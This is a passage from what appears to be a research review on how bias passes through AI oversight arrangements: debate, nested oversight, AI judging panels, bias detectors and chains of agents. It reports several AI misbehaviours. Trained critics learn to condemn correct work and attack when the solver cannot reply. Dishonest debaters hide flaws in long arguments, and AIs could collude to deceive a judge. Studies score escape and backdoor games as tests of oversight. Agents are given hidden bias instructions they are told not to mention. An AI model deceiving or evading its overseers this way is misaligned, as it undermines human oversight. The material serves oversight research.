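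Wells and colleagues saw worse overcorrection in *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, using a Qwen model as debater and a small Llama model as judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer version of the debate, it first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected correct solutions increasingly often. In the rating example, an opponent that learned to underrate the code by 20 points instead of 6 would change the leftover bias from +2 to −5.

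The solver still became more accurate during this training, because a better solution remained its best response even to an unfair critic. Unfair critics may therefore be tolerable if the aim is only to train a better solver, but they are a bigger problem for a judge deciding whether to accept a particular solution.

The opponent may not need special training. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* imitates training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and favoring those the judge rates highest. On a set of programming problems, this raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic largely fixed the problem. Choosing the most damaging of several critiques made no further detectable difference, but the experiment used only 28 problems in three subjects and could have missed a small effect.

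### Unequal skill and flaws that nobody raises

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, expect debates between better debaters to produce better judgments as long as skill at refuting keeps pace with skill at arguing. Two copies of one model can still be unevenly matched. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue better for positions that agree with their own beliefs, which gives the truth an advantage when those beliefs are true. If both copies share a false belief, the copy arguing for the truth is likely to be less convincing. Debate would then be weakest on the errors the model makes consistently, which are the ones that produce directional bias.

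Opponents also can't cancel an error they don't notice. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, 46% of the judges' mistakes occurred when the debater with the correct answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. Those mistakes should become rarer as debaters improve, but two copies of a model will tend to miss the same things. In a discussion of Elasky and colleagues' work, *When does debate help a weak judge*, a commenter suggests taking the critic from a different model family, since one from the judge's own family may share its blind spots. The same applies to a critic related to the reporter. (Two AIs could also agree to deceive the judge, like the paired go-betweens in the economic models.)

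### Arguments too long for the judge to check

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an organizer checking an AI's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Suppose the schedule has to meet 100 requirements and breaks one. An organizer who picks requirements at random has to check 95 for a 95% chance of finding the conflict. An opponent who knows where the conflict is can point to it, and the organizer then needs only one check.

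The opponent is much less useful if it knows that the schedule can't work but not why. A dishonest debater can exploit this by building a long argument with a flaw that nobody can find in a reasonable time. Debate theorists call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem. An honest opponent can then only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest opponent would also say about a sound argument.

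Theorists have designed forms of debate to deal with this. In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed *doubly-efficient debate*, in which an honest debater needs only a practical amount of computation, even against an opponent with vastly more. In 2025, they proposed *prover–estimator debate* to handle obfuscated arguments. One AI breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent if the argument is stable, meaning roughly that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates.

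These results describe what the best strategies would achieve, but training may not find those strategies. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) ran prover–estimator games with AI agents. The agents ended up exploiting weaknesses in the estimator or settling into exchanges that conveyed no information.

The proofs also need a reliable judge. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the formal analyses of debate reduce a large question to a few small ones for a human, and treat the human's answers to those as correct by definition. If the human leans one way on the small questions, the final verdict can inherit the lean, and neither debater can appeal. Zhang and colleagues' own method allows for human mistakes, but someone has to supply a limit on how often they occur. That is possible for a schedule with fixed requirements, but much harder for a judgment such as whether code is ready to ship.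 Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and that a varied jury might reduce the risk. (Panels of AI judges are a separate subject.)

### Nested oversight

In *nested oversight*, people use a model they trust to oversee a somewhat stronger one. If that succeeds, they trust the stronger model and use it to oversee the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate how likely the whole sequence is to work. They treat each step as a game between an overseer and a stronger AI that tries to defeat it, and rate both with the *Elo* system from chess. The overseer's chance of winning depends on the gap between the two ratings:

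chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

The gap is the opponent's rating minus the overseer's. The overseer has a 50% chance of success if the ratings are equal and a 9% chance if the opponent is 400 points ahead. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Three steps that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed only 73% of the time.

More steps can still help, because each one covers a smaller gap. Suppose we want to oversee a model 400 points above the one we trust, in a game that gives an overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. In a single step, the model's extra ability cancels this advantage, so oversight succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, each opponent is only 200 points above its overseer, so each step succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps, the total falls to 52% because there are more chances to fail.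 If the game gives the overseer no advantage, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps succeed 6% of the time.

Engels and colleagues had AI models play four games, including debate, to estimate how strongly each game favors the overseer. In debate, the overseer was the judge. They then calculated the best result for a 400-point gap in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance that every step succeeds |
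|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden traitor | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Find a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. The figures for the other games are far lower, but random play almost never wins those games. More capable models were better judges but no better at defeating the judge, which is an encouraging sign for debate. The debaters and judges were models from 2025 or earlier, and the 51.7% depends on how hard the questions were for them.

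The 51.7% success rate doesn't show which side the errors favor. The 48.3% of cases that fail could all favor the reporter, which would be a large directional bias, or they could be split evenly between the two sides, which would be no directional bias. Multiplying success rates also leaves out the possibility that a later overseer undoes an earlier one's mistake. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on each other in ways that make errors grow or shrink. To measure the bias, an experimenter would have to record which side won each wrong verdict and carry the error from one step into the next.

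## AI judging panels: a critic and a meta-judge compared

Developers often use AI models to grade other models' output, because having people grade thousands of answers is slow and expensive. These AI judges have biases, such as a preference for longer answers, and one proposed remedy is to have several models judge together. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether two common kinds of panel make such biases stronger or weaker.

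In both kinds of panel, the models read a question and two answers and score each answer from 1 to 10, and the answer with the higher score wins. In the *critic* arrangement, a judge scores the answers and explains its scores. A critic then attacks the explanation and gives its own scores, and the judge keeps or changes its verdict. This goes on for three rounds, and the judge's last verdict counts. In the *meta-judge* arrangement, two to four models score the answers separately, and a meta-judge reads their verdicts and either selects the best one or writes its own.

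The critic is a reviewer in the sense used here, but the model it criticizes also makes the final decision, unlike in a debate before a weaker judge. The experiment has no separate reporter whose bias the panel could remove, so it measures only how the panel affects its members' own biases.

### Four edits and the consistency rate

The test method comes from *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The panel judges the same pair of answers twice, once in its original form and once after an edit that shouldn't affect the verdict.

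| Bias | Edit |
|---|---|
| Position | Swap the order of the two answers |
| Length | Make the second answer longer but no better |
| Majority opinion | Add a statement that most people prefer one of the answers |
| Prior reasoning | Tell the judge to work through the question before comparing the answers |

The *consistency rate* is the share of pairs for which the verdict stays the same. A rate of 0.8 means the edit changed one verdict in five.

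Ma and colleagues used 480 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding, and 439 from CALM, Ye and colleagues' collection. The judges, all from 2024 or early 2025, were GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1.

### What the panels did

The Qwen model served most often as the judge. On its own, it had a consistency rate of 0.772 on MT-Bench, meaning that about 77% of its verdicts stayed the same when the answers swapped places. With GPT-4o-mini as critic, the rate was 0.621 after one round and 0.642 after the full three rounds. The drop after one round depended heavily on the critic. Llama lowered the rate only to 0.754, while DeepSeek-V3 lowered it to 0.594.

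Consistency fell in the first round in all 72 combinations of judge, critic, dataset and bias, by about 0.08 on average. Later rounds did not change it significantly overall. Meta-judges did much better, averaging 0.014 below the same model judging alone. They were significantly less consistent when they read two verdicts, but not when they read three or four. Ma and colleagues found no significant difference between meta-judges that wrote a verdict and those that selected one, although their introduction says that writing one reduces bias more.

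They also tried adding an agent that can't have a position bias. It uses PINE, which changes how a model processes its input so that the order of the answers has no effect. The table shows the results of the position test with GPT-4o-mini as the judge or meta-judge.

| Arrangement | MT-Bench | CALM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.793 | 0.793 |
| GPT-4o-mini as critic, three rounds | 0.648 | 0.692 |
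| Llama as critic, three rounds | 0.765 | 0.722 |
| PINE agent as critic, three rounds | 0.831 | 0.815 |
| Meta-judge selects from four verdicts | 0.823 | 0.831 |
| Meta-judge writes its own after reading four | 0.819 | 0.854 |
| Meta-judge writes its own after reading four and PINE's | 0.817 | 0.863 |

Each dataset has fewer than 500 pairs, so gaps of two or three points could be chance. The 14.5-point drop on MT-Bench with a second GPT-4o-mini as critic is too large to be chance.

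The PINE critic prevented this drop, but it didn't always improve on a judge working alone. Llama's consistency on CALM was 0.823 alone and 0.788 after three rounds with the PINE critic. In the meta-judge arrangement, the PINE agent made little difference, and meta-judges selected its verdicts less often than random picking would have. They apparently didn't detect that its verdicts were free of position bias. The agent also ran on Qwen 1.5, an older model, so its explanations may have been less convincing than the other agents'.

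### Less steady or more biased?

Ma and colleagues conclude that the critic arrangement amplifies bias. But the consistency rate can't establish this, because it also falls when a judge becomes less steady. Suppose a judge has no position bias but picks its usual answer only 87% of the time. Two independent verdicts then agree with probability 0.87² + 0.13², or about 0.77. If the judge picks its usual answer only 75% of the time, they agree with probability 0.625. A judge without position bias could therefore produce almost exactly the Qwen model's rates before and after one round with the GPT-4o-mini critic.

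The critic's instructions make this explanation more plausible, because they required it to find weaknesses in the judge's reasoning and encouraged it to disagree. Under this pressure, a judge may change its verdict in one version of a close case but not in the other. Every agent also saw the edit, so the critic was usually exposed to the same source of bias as the judge. The result doesn't show what a critic would do if it saw only the unedited answers, or if it were free to agree, as it was in Elasky and colleagues' debates.

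Ye and colleagues' original method includes a partial control, in which the judge evaluates the same pair again without any edit. They call this control's result the consistency rate, and use "robustness rate" for what Ma and colleagues call consistency. Ma and colleagues report no such control. They did set the randomness of the models' output close to zero, so an exact repeat might have changed few verdicts. But even a harmless edit changes the judge's input, and a small difference in its first explanation can grow as the critic replies. A better control would be an edit that favors neither answer, such as a change in spacing.

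The test of prior reasoning comes close to this, because telling a judge to think first doesn't favor either answer. It produced the largest average fall in the first round, about 0.11, compared with 0.04 for majority opinion. If the critic mainly amplified directional bias, we would expect majority opinion to produce the larger fall. A changed verdict in the prior reasoning test may be an improvement, and Ye and colleagues score that test by the change in accuracy instead.

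The PINE result is some evidence for Ma and colleagues' interpretation, since a critic without position bias did much less harm. However, that critic's comments would also vary less when the answers swapped places, which would make the judge's decisions more consistent. The judge may also have been less influenced by comments from an older model.

Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation*, compared swapping the order of the answers with simply asking again. Their models chose between competing answers to mathematics problems and then chose a second time. When nothing had changed, the share of wrong choices the models reversed was 32.5 percentage points higher than the share of right ones. Swapping the order widened this gap only slightly, to 34.3 points. Showing the strongest rival answer twice and the chosen answer once worked best,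 reversing 59.8% of wrong choices and 19.1% of right ones, a gap of 40.7 points. A verdict that changes on the second choice is therefore a good reason for a direct check, whether or not bias caused the change.

To measure the bias itself, Ma and colleagues would have had to count how many verdicts moved toward the longer answer and how many moved away from it. With the GPT-4o-mini critic, lengthening the second answer changed about 190 of the Qwen model's 480 MT-Bench verdicts in the first round. If those changes split evenly between the two directions, the edit caused no directional bias, but if 150 went toward the longer answer and 40 went away from it, the bias was large.

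### Panels scored against people

In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the direction of bias. They had six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5, score 600 Korean essays and 700 news summaries from 1 to 5, and compared the scores with human ratings. In the main arrangement, a strict judge and a lenient judge running on the same model read each other's scores and reasons over four rounds. The final score was the average of their last two scores.

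| Average score minus human average | Essays | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary judge | −0.14 | −0.35 |
| Strict judge alone | −0.75 | −0.61 |
| Lenient judge alone | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Midpoint of strict and lenient | −0.33 | −0.34 |
| Strict and lenient after discussion | −0.59 | −0.45 |
| Two neutral judges after discussion | −0.24 | −0.32 |

If each judge had kept the score it gave alone, the panel's score would have been the midpoint. The discussion lowered it further, so the strict judge had more influence than the lenient one. Two neutral judges who discussed the essays in the same way stayed close to the ordinary judge, which suggests that the harm came mostly from the strict instruction rather than the discussion. The same may be true of Ma and colleagues' critic, though a critic equally harsh about both answers wouldn't necessarily change which one wins.

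Some of the panels also looked more reliable than they were. On the essays, the two Qwen3.5-9B judges started a full point apart and almost agreed after one round, but on scores well below the human ones. A final judge who took their agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been misled.

The lenient judge, working alone, was closer to the human scores than the ordinary judge. Its generous instructions seem to have cancelled most of the models' own harshness. However, it was slightly worse at ranking the essays and summaries.

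Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, offers a model of how a small shared bias can take over a panel. Let *m* be the panel's average vote, from −1 if everyone picks one answer to +1 if everyone picks the other. In simplified form, the average in the next round is

tanh(*am* + *b*)

where *b* is the members' own bias and *a* is how strongly they follow one another. The value of *a* rises with the number of votes each member sees and falls with the randomness of its output. Suppose *b* is 0.05, so that about 52.5% of independent votes go to the favored answer. With *a* = 0.5, the share settles at 55%. With *a* = 1.5, it climbs to 94%. The tipping point is around *a* = 1, though it is less sharp in small panels.

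Okawa tested this with six copies of one model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, that compared answers written by the two models. When the copies' output had little randomness, they settled within one or two rounds on favoring their own model's answers, and agreed less with human raters. In a later test, panels that mixed different levels of randomness were less biased and more accurate. Ma and colleagues also used very little randomness and saw most of the change in the first round, but they instructed their critic to disagree, while Okawa models agents that tend to conform.

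### How much a larger pool adds

A meta-judge who reads four verdicts has less than four verdicts' worth of evidence if the judges make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, and estimate that the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The usual formula for *n* judges with correlation *ρ*,

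*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

gives the same figure. It also sets a limit of 1/*ρ*, so at this correlation no panel could be worth more than 4.8 independent judges, however large it was.

Other panels have had much higher correlations. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for juries of copies of one Qwen3 model, so nine copies count for barely more than one judge. Mixing model families did not make the errors independent when all the judges had the same prompt. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge beat the panel because the majority vote diluted its verdicts with weaker, redundant ones.

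Averaging does not remove a bias that every panel member shares. The largest shared bias may be style bias, which Ma and colleagues didn't test. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared five judges from four providers and found position biases of at most 0.04 but style biases of 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favor of formatted text over plain prose.

### Trained bias detectors

Developers can add a model that only looks for bias, rather than another judge. Yang, Bao and colleagues, in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025), trained such a detector on about 1,670 examples. It reads the question, the answers and the judge's verdict, then explains whether the verdict is biased. If it finds bias, the judge reads the explanation and decides again. For training, a verdict counted as biased only if the judge was right about the original answers but wrong after they were edited.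 This is a better measure than the consistency rate because it ignores changes from wrong to right.

The 8-billion-parameter version of the detector raised eight judges' average accuracy by 37 points in the length test, by 10 points when a false majority opinion supported the wrong answer, and by 8.5 points when the wrong answers had a more cheerful tone. It also raised position consistency by 7 points. The length test was extreme, though, because it set a bare correct number against a wrong solution averaging 139 tokens (word fragments). In a length test on LLMBar, an outside benchmark, the same version raised average accuracy only from 68.1% to 69.1%. A larger version reached 79.2%.

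A detector can also overcorrect. Yang and colleagues trained another version to answer only yes or no. When they changed the test so that the longer answer was always correct, this version's accuracy fell to zero, because it had learned to count length against an answer. The version that wrote explanations stayed accurate. But the judge still has to accept the correction, and larger judges such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 more often kept verdicts that the detector had flagged.

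The 8-billion-parameter detector works less well with newer judges in some respects. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested it on Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*. It still helped with length, majority-opinion and tone biases, but it lowered position consistency for all three judges, from 0.84 to 0.60 for Gemma 4. On three biases that were not in its training data, it lowered accuracy in five of nine cases.

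Asking the judge to check its own verdict for a named bias and then decide again worked better, improving results in 20 of 21 combinations of judge and bias. Self-review did better here than in the triage simulation, perhaps because these judges knew what to look for. When Claude looked for "any systematic bias" instead, it improved less on length bias but about as much on position bias.

False authority can still mislead current AI judges. When wrong answers included invented academic citations, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 79% of the time. Reviewing its own verdicts fixed 26% of its errors, while a warning before it judged fixed 58%. During self-review, it often identified a citation as fake but still called its verdict unbiased. Unlike the coin-jar advisers, the model that wrote these answers had no chance to adapt to the warning.

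## Chains of AI agents: when later stages amplify or reduce a bias

In a chain of AI agents, each agent after the first works mainly from what earlier agents wrote, whereas the members of an AI judging panel all read the same answers. Developers use chains to divide up long jobs. One agent might collect the facts, a second analyze them and a third write the report. Every agent after the first is partly a reviewer, so each one can correct a bias or add to it before the final decision.

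### Repeated handoffs

Suppose every later agent puts a weight *k* on its own view, which has a bias *c*, and the rest on the report it receives. After *n* of these agents, a starting bias *b* becomes

*c* + (1 − *k*)ⁿ(*b* − *c*)

With *k* = 0.6 and *c* = 0, a bias of 10 points shrinks to 4, then 1.6, then 0.64. If the agents all lean 6 points too high (*c* = 6), the 10-point bias settles at about 6, but a report that starts with no bias also drifts up to about 6. The bias at the end of a long chain therefore depends on the bias its agents share and hardly at all on the first report.

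In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) found this pattern in how certain a text sounds. They wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners with the same facts but different degrees of certainty. Gemini 3.0 Flash then relayed each text 100 times, instructed to share the important parts with the next agent. On an assertiveness scale from 0 to 10, the texts started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all finished near 4.4, as cautious claims became firmer and overconfident ones milder. The final score reflects the model's habits, not the evidence about sweeteners, which no agent in the chain could look up.

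Averaging of this kind can't push a bias beyond both *b* and *c*, but agents can do so in other ways, such as by counting an earlier agent's opinion as fresh support for their own. Suppose a model prefers option A to option B by 55% to 45%. A second copy with the same preference treats the first copy's answer as independent evidence and multiplies the odds, which gives 60%. A third copy gets to 65% and a fourth to 69%. Multiplying the odds would be correct if each copy had separate evidence, but here it counts one preference four times.

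### A bias planted on purpose

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, planted a bias in a known direction and measured how much of it reached the final decision. Their agents predicted which students would fail a course, using records of 395 mathematics students and 649 students of Portuguese. They compared three arrangements:

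- A predicting agent works alone.
- An explaining agent first summarizes patterns in the data for the predicting agent.
- A conventional statistical model also makes a prediction. If it and the predicting agent agree on pass or fail, that result stands. If they disagree, a judge agent decides, using the student's record, the explanation and both predictions.

The bias was a hidden instruction to favor female students in borderline cases and not to mention it. Another version favored male students. The agents' ordinary instructions still asked them to be fair, and the statistical model never received the hidden instruction.

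To measure the effect, Wu and colleagues defined *Favor Bias Strength*, or FBS. It compares predicted failure rates in a biased run with those in a clean run:

FBS = (favored group's clean rate − its biased rate) + (other group's biased rate − its clean rate)

Suppose the clean chain predicts that 30% of women and 34% of men will fail, and the biased chain predicts 20% and 37%. The women's rate falls by 10 points and the men's rises by 3, so FBS is 0.13. An FBS of zero means the instruction had no net effect. Because FBS subtracts the clean run, it leaves out any bias the models already had, including any that the statistical model learned from past results.

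When the predicting agent was biased toward women on the mathematics data, the average FBS of five AI models was 0.205 in the second arrangement. Adding the statistical model and an unbiased judge reduced it to 0.054, a fall of 74%, which is a correction rate of 0.74 in the chain model. The fall ranged from 84% for Gemini 3 to 30% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Claude's could have been due to chance.

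The safeguard worked much less well when every agent had the hidden instruction. Average FBS then fell by only 30%, from 0.225 to 0.157. Wu and colleagues explain that biased agents disagree with the statistical model more often, and each disagreement goes to a judge with the same bias.

### Do planted biases add up to more than their sum?

Wu and colleagues also conclude that when several agents are biased, the combined effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects. Their main example is Gemini 3 in the third arrangement, where the separate effects add up to 0.188 but FBS was 0.366 with all three agents biased. They report similar patterns in other models, but their figures don't support this. The figures come from a table that covers mathematics students and a bias toward women.

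| Model | Explainer only | Predictor only | Judge only | Sum | All three | Difference (rough SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.001 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.070 | 0.103 | +0.033 (0.05) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.055 | 0.053 | 0.076 | 0.184 | 0.090 | −0.094 (0.07) |
| Gemini 3 | 0.103 | 0.077 | 0.008 | 0.188 | 0.366 | +0.178 (0.03) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.040 | 0.065 | 0.023 | 0.128 | 0.083 | −0.045 (0.09) |
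| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.087 | 0.044 | 0.063 | 0.194 | 0.143 | −0.051 (0.07) |
| Average | 0.057 | 0.054 | 0.042 | 0.153 | 0.157 | +0.004 |

The combined effect was larger than the sum for two models and smaller for three. On average the two were almost equal.

The standard deviations in the last column are calculated from those Wu and colleagues give for each estimate, assuming the errors are independent. The errors aren't fully independent, because every estimate uses the same students and the same clean run. But even if they combined in the worst possible way, the standard deviation for Gemini would be 0.065, and its excess would still be 2.7 times that. None of the other four differences is clearly distinguishable from zero. The test set was also small, with about 79 students, and each direction of bias had only one wording.

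Gemini's excess nearly disappears in the Portuguese data, where the separate effects add up to 0.113 and the combined effect was 0.140. The other models are again mixed, with two above the sum and two below. For a bias toward men, Wu and colleagues don't report the explainer and judge separately in this arrangement, so the combined effect can't be compared with a sum. In the shorter chain of explainer and predictor, they describe the combined effect as less than the sum of the separate effects.

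A judge who decides only disagreements could produce an excess like Gemini's. Suppose that, among women the statistical model expects to fail, an unbiased predicting agent disagrees with the model on 10% and a biased one on 40%. Suppose also that an unbiased judge sides with the agent in 20% of disagreements and a biased judge in 90%. With no planted bias, 2% of these women get a pass. A biased agent alone raises that to 8%, a biased judge alone to 9%, and the two together to 36%. The separate increases of 6 and 7 points add up to 13, but the combined increase is 34.

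These numbers are invented, but Gemini's results fit the pattern. With a biased explainer and predictor but an unbiased judge, its FBS was 0.141, less than the sum of those two effects. It rose to 0.366 when the judge was biased too, although bias in the judge alone had barely any effect. The same chain can also produce less than the sum, because the number of borderline students is limited, and once one biased agent has moved a student from fail to pass, a second can't move her again.

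### Four agents in a line

*Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2026) tested agents without planting a bias in them. It used 70 scenarios adapted from an Anthropic test of discrimination, such as deciding who should receive a kidney or a work visa. Each scenario offered three people of different ages, genders and races. An agent gave each person a probability of being the right choice, with reasons. The next agent read the question and all the earlier reasoning before giving its own probabilities.

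Li and colleagues measured how unevenly an agent spread its probabilities, using the *Gini coefficient*, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is zero when all three people get the same probability. With three people, it is proportional to the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities.

In a line of four identical agents, this measure rose from the first agent to the last in seven of the eight AI models, by between 22% and 65%. It fell by 20% in Gemini 1.5 Pro, although Li and colleagues describe the rise as consistent. For DeepSeek-R1, the average gap between the highest and lowest probabilities rose from 40 points at the first agent to 53, 55 and 58 at the next three. Most of the growth came at the first handoff, so the gap seems to be settling at a new level rather than growing steadily, as it would if each agent multiplied the odds. All eight models date from early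 2025 or before.

Li and colleagues suggest that a later agent treats an earlier agent's weak reasons as real evidence. With two DeepSeek models, the bias measure rose less when each agent saw only the previous agent's reasoning instead of the whole history. This supports their explanation, since an agent that reads three versions of one argument may count it more than once.

Other layouts didn't prevent the rise. Li and colleagues had agents with different professions work side by side or read each other's reasoning before a final agent summarized the discussion. In all three layouts, the last agent's answers were more uneven than the first agent's for all eight models. The increase was sometimes tiny. When DeepSeek-R1 agents worked side by side, unevenness rose only from 0.278 to 0.284, because the lawyer agent's answers were much more even than the others'.

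### A correction that didn't last

In another version of the line, Li and colleagues gave the four agents different jobs. The Judger made an initial assessment, the Analyst examined the question in more depth, the Reflector evaluated the earlier agents' judgments, and the Summarizer combined everything into a final answer.

| Model | Judger | Analyst | Reflector | Summarizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
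| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.116 | 0.147 | 0.091 | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.271 | 0.356 | 0.261 | 0.304 |
| Step-1-flash | 0.069 | 0.059 | 0.050 | 0.089 |
| GPT-4o | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.101 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.091 | 0.131 | 0.120 | 0.151 |
| GLM-4v-flash | 0.143 | 0.177 | 0.203 | 0.259 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.134 | 0.158 | 0.157 | 0.171 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.082 | 0.115 | 0.116 | 0.128 |

The Reflector's answers were more even than the Analyst's in six of the eight models, although the difference in Qwen-Max was negligible. Unevenness fell by 38% in DeepSeek-V3 and 27% in DeepSeek-R1, which brought both below the first agent's level. It then rose at the Summarizer in every model, and in all but DeepSeek-R1 it ended higher than at any earlier stage.

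Part of the explanation may be that the Summarizer could still read the Judger's and Analyst's reasoning, because the Reflector had added a milder opinion without withdrawing the stronger ones. But averaging the earlier answers would not be enough to undo the correction. An average of several sets of probabilities can't be more uneven than the most uneven of them, so the Summarizers in the other seven models must have done more than take any fixed average.

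In a published example using Qwen-Max, a kidney could go to a patient aged 50, 80 or 90. The Judger gave the 50-year-old 80%, and the Analyst raised this to 90%. The Reflector called their analyses "reasonable and largely fair" and went back to 80%. Because the Reflector lowered the number without disputing the argument about age, all three agents still agreed that age was important. The Summarizer noted this agreement and returned to 90%.

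A developer who measured only the Reflector's output would have reported that the correction worked for DeepSeek-V3, even though bias was 27% higher at the end of the chain than at the start. An audit partner would face the same problem if a manager toned down a conclusion but left the one-sided memo in the file.

### What the concentration measure leaves out

The Gini coefficient rises when an agent becomes more confident in a choice, whether or not the choice is biased. For example, there are medical reasons to give a scarce kidney to a 50-year-old rather than a 90-year-old, so an agent that becomes more confident in that choice may or may not be becoming more prejudiced. The instructions also told the agents to consider age, race and gender, so the agents were partly following instructions when they gave weight to these factors.

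Like the consistency rate used for judging panels, the measure doesn't record direction. If one agent gives the three people 60%, 20% and 20%, and the next gives them 20%, 20% and 60%, the measure stays the same even though the preferred person has changed. If every agent prefers the same person with growing confidence, a judge who looks only at the top choice will make the same decision at every stage.

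Li and colleagues examined the direction of bias in one case, a four-agent DeepSeek-V3 chain whose final choices tended to favor younger people, women and Black people. But without the first agent's choices for comparison, we can't tell whether the later agents strengthened these preferences or just passed them on. The meaning of a preference is also sometimes unclear. In one scenario, the agents had to consider whether to suspend a user's account and were told to decide whom to "prioritize", which could mean either suspending that person or protecting them.

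A fall in measured bias isn't always an improvement. In a DeepSeek-V3 example about which of three people to date, the first three agents favored the youngest. The fourth gave almost equal probabilities, but its explanation was about an insurance claim for water damage, so it had apparently answered the wrong question.

The formula Li and colleagues print also doesn't match their worked example. The formula divides by *k* − 1, where *k* is the number of options (not the correction rate here), but the example divides by *k*. Probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% score 0.4 with the first divisor and 0.267 with the second. The reported results appear to follow the example. The percentage changes are the same either way, because the two versions always differ by the same factor.

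One of their tests, a single example, does show a directional shift. Without extra information, a Gemini agent assigned probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% to three visa applicants aged 40, 60 and 90. Li and colleagues then added a sentence saying that young people often accomplish innovative things. The first agent raised the 40-year-old to 60%, and the second, third and fourth each gave 70%. Most of the shift came from the first agent's response to the added sentence, and the later agents increased it slightly and corrected none of it.

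### Outside evidence and shared bias

Wu and colleagues' statistical model removed most of a bias, while Li and colleagues' Reflector at best reduced one for a single stage. The statistical model made its own prediction from the students' records and had never seen the biased instruction. The Reflector had only the question and the earlier agents' arguments, and it ran on the same AI model as those agents. A later stage seems to reduce a bias when it has evidence from outside the chain and doesn't share the bias. It needs both, because Wu and colleagues' judge could also read the students' records but let much of the bias through when it had the hidden instruction. These were quite different experiments, though, and neither varied the two conditions separately.

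As with judging panels, mixing different AI models isn't a dependable remedy. When Li and colleagues mixed DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini, the concentration measure still rose by 44%, compared with 20% for DeepSeek-R1 alone and 104% for GPT-4o-mini alone. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, had 20 groups of three different models discuss people's incomes or credit risks. (These were discussions and not chains.) On most measures, the typical group had a slightly smaller gap between men and women than its members had alone, but a few gaps grew as much as tenfold. Those are relative changes, so some of the largest may have started from very small gaps. In one group, the members' accuracy differed between the sexes by 11 or 12 points when they worked alone and by 13 or 14 after discussion. (Errors that different models share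 without any planted instruction are a separate problem, which also arises in AI peer review.)

Outside evidence helps most when it comes early. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted 346 false figures in the first stage of a chain that wrote financial reports. These were individual errors rather than a directional bias, but they show how later stages can hide a mistake. For example, a false cost figure becomes a false growth rate, and then a sentence about a company facing higher costs. Without the source documents, GPT-4o flagged 72.0% of the errors after the first stage and 50.9% after the fourth.

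Singh and Pawar then added an automatic check against reference figures. When it ran after every handoff, 16.2% of the errors survived to the final report, compared with 58.4% when it ran only at the end and 60.7% without it. This comparison is uneven because no later agent could correct the errors flagged at the end. The more useful result is that the first handoff check caught 75.4% of the errors, while all the checks together caught 76.9%. In about a third of the cases caught, the next agent failed to use the correction and left a gap in the report.

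Wording that might make a judge cautious also disappears early. Ghafouri and Ferrara sent a news article through the same kind of relay and tracked 26 details. The city's name always survived, but hedges typically disappeared at the first handoff and quotations within the first three. Human readers found texts from the ends of such chains more credible than the originals.

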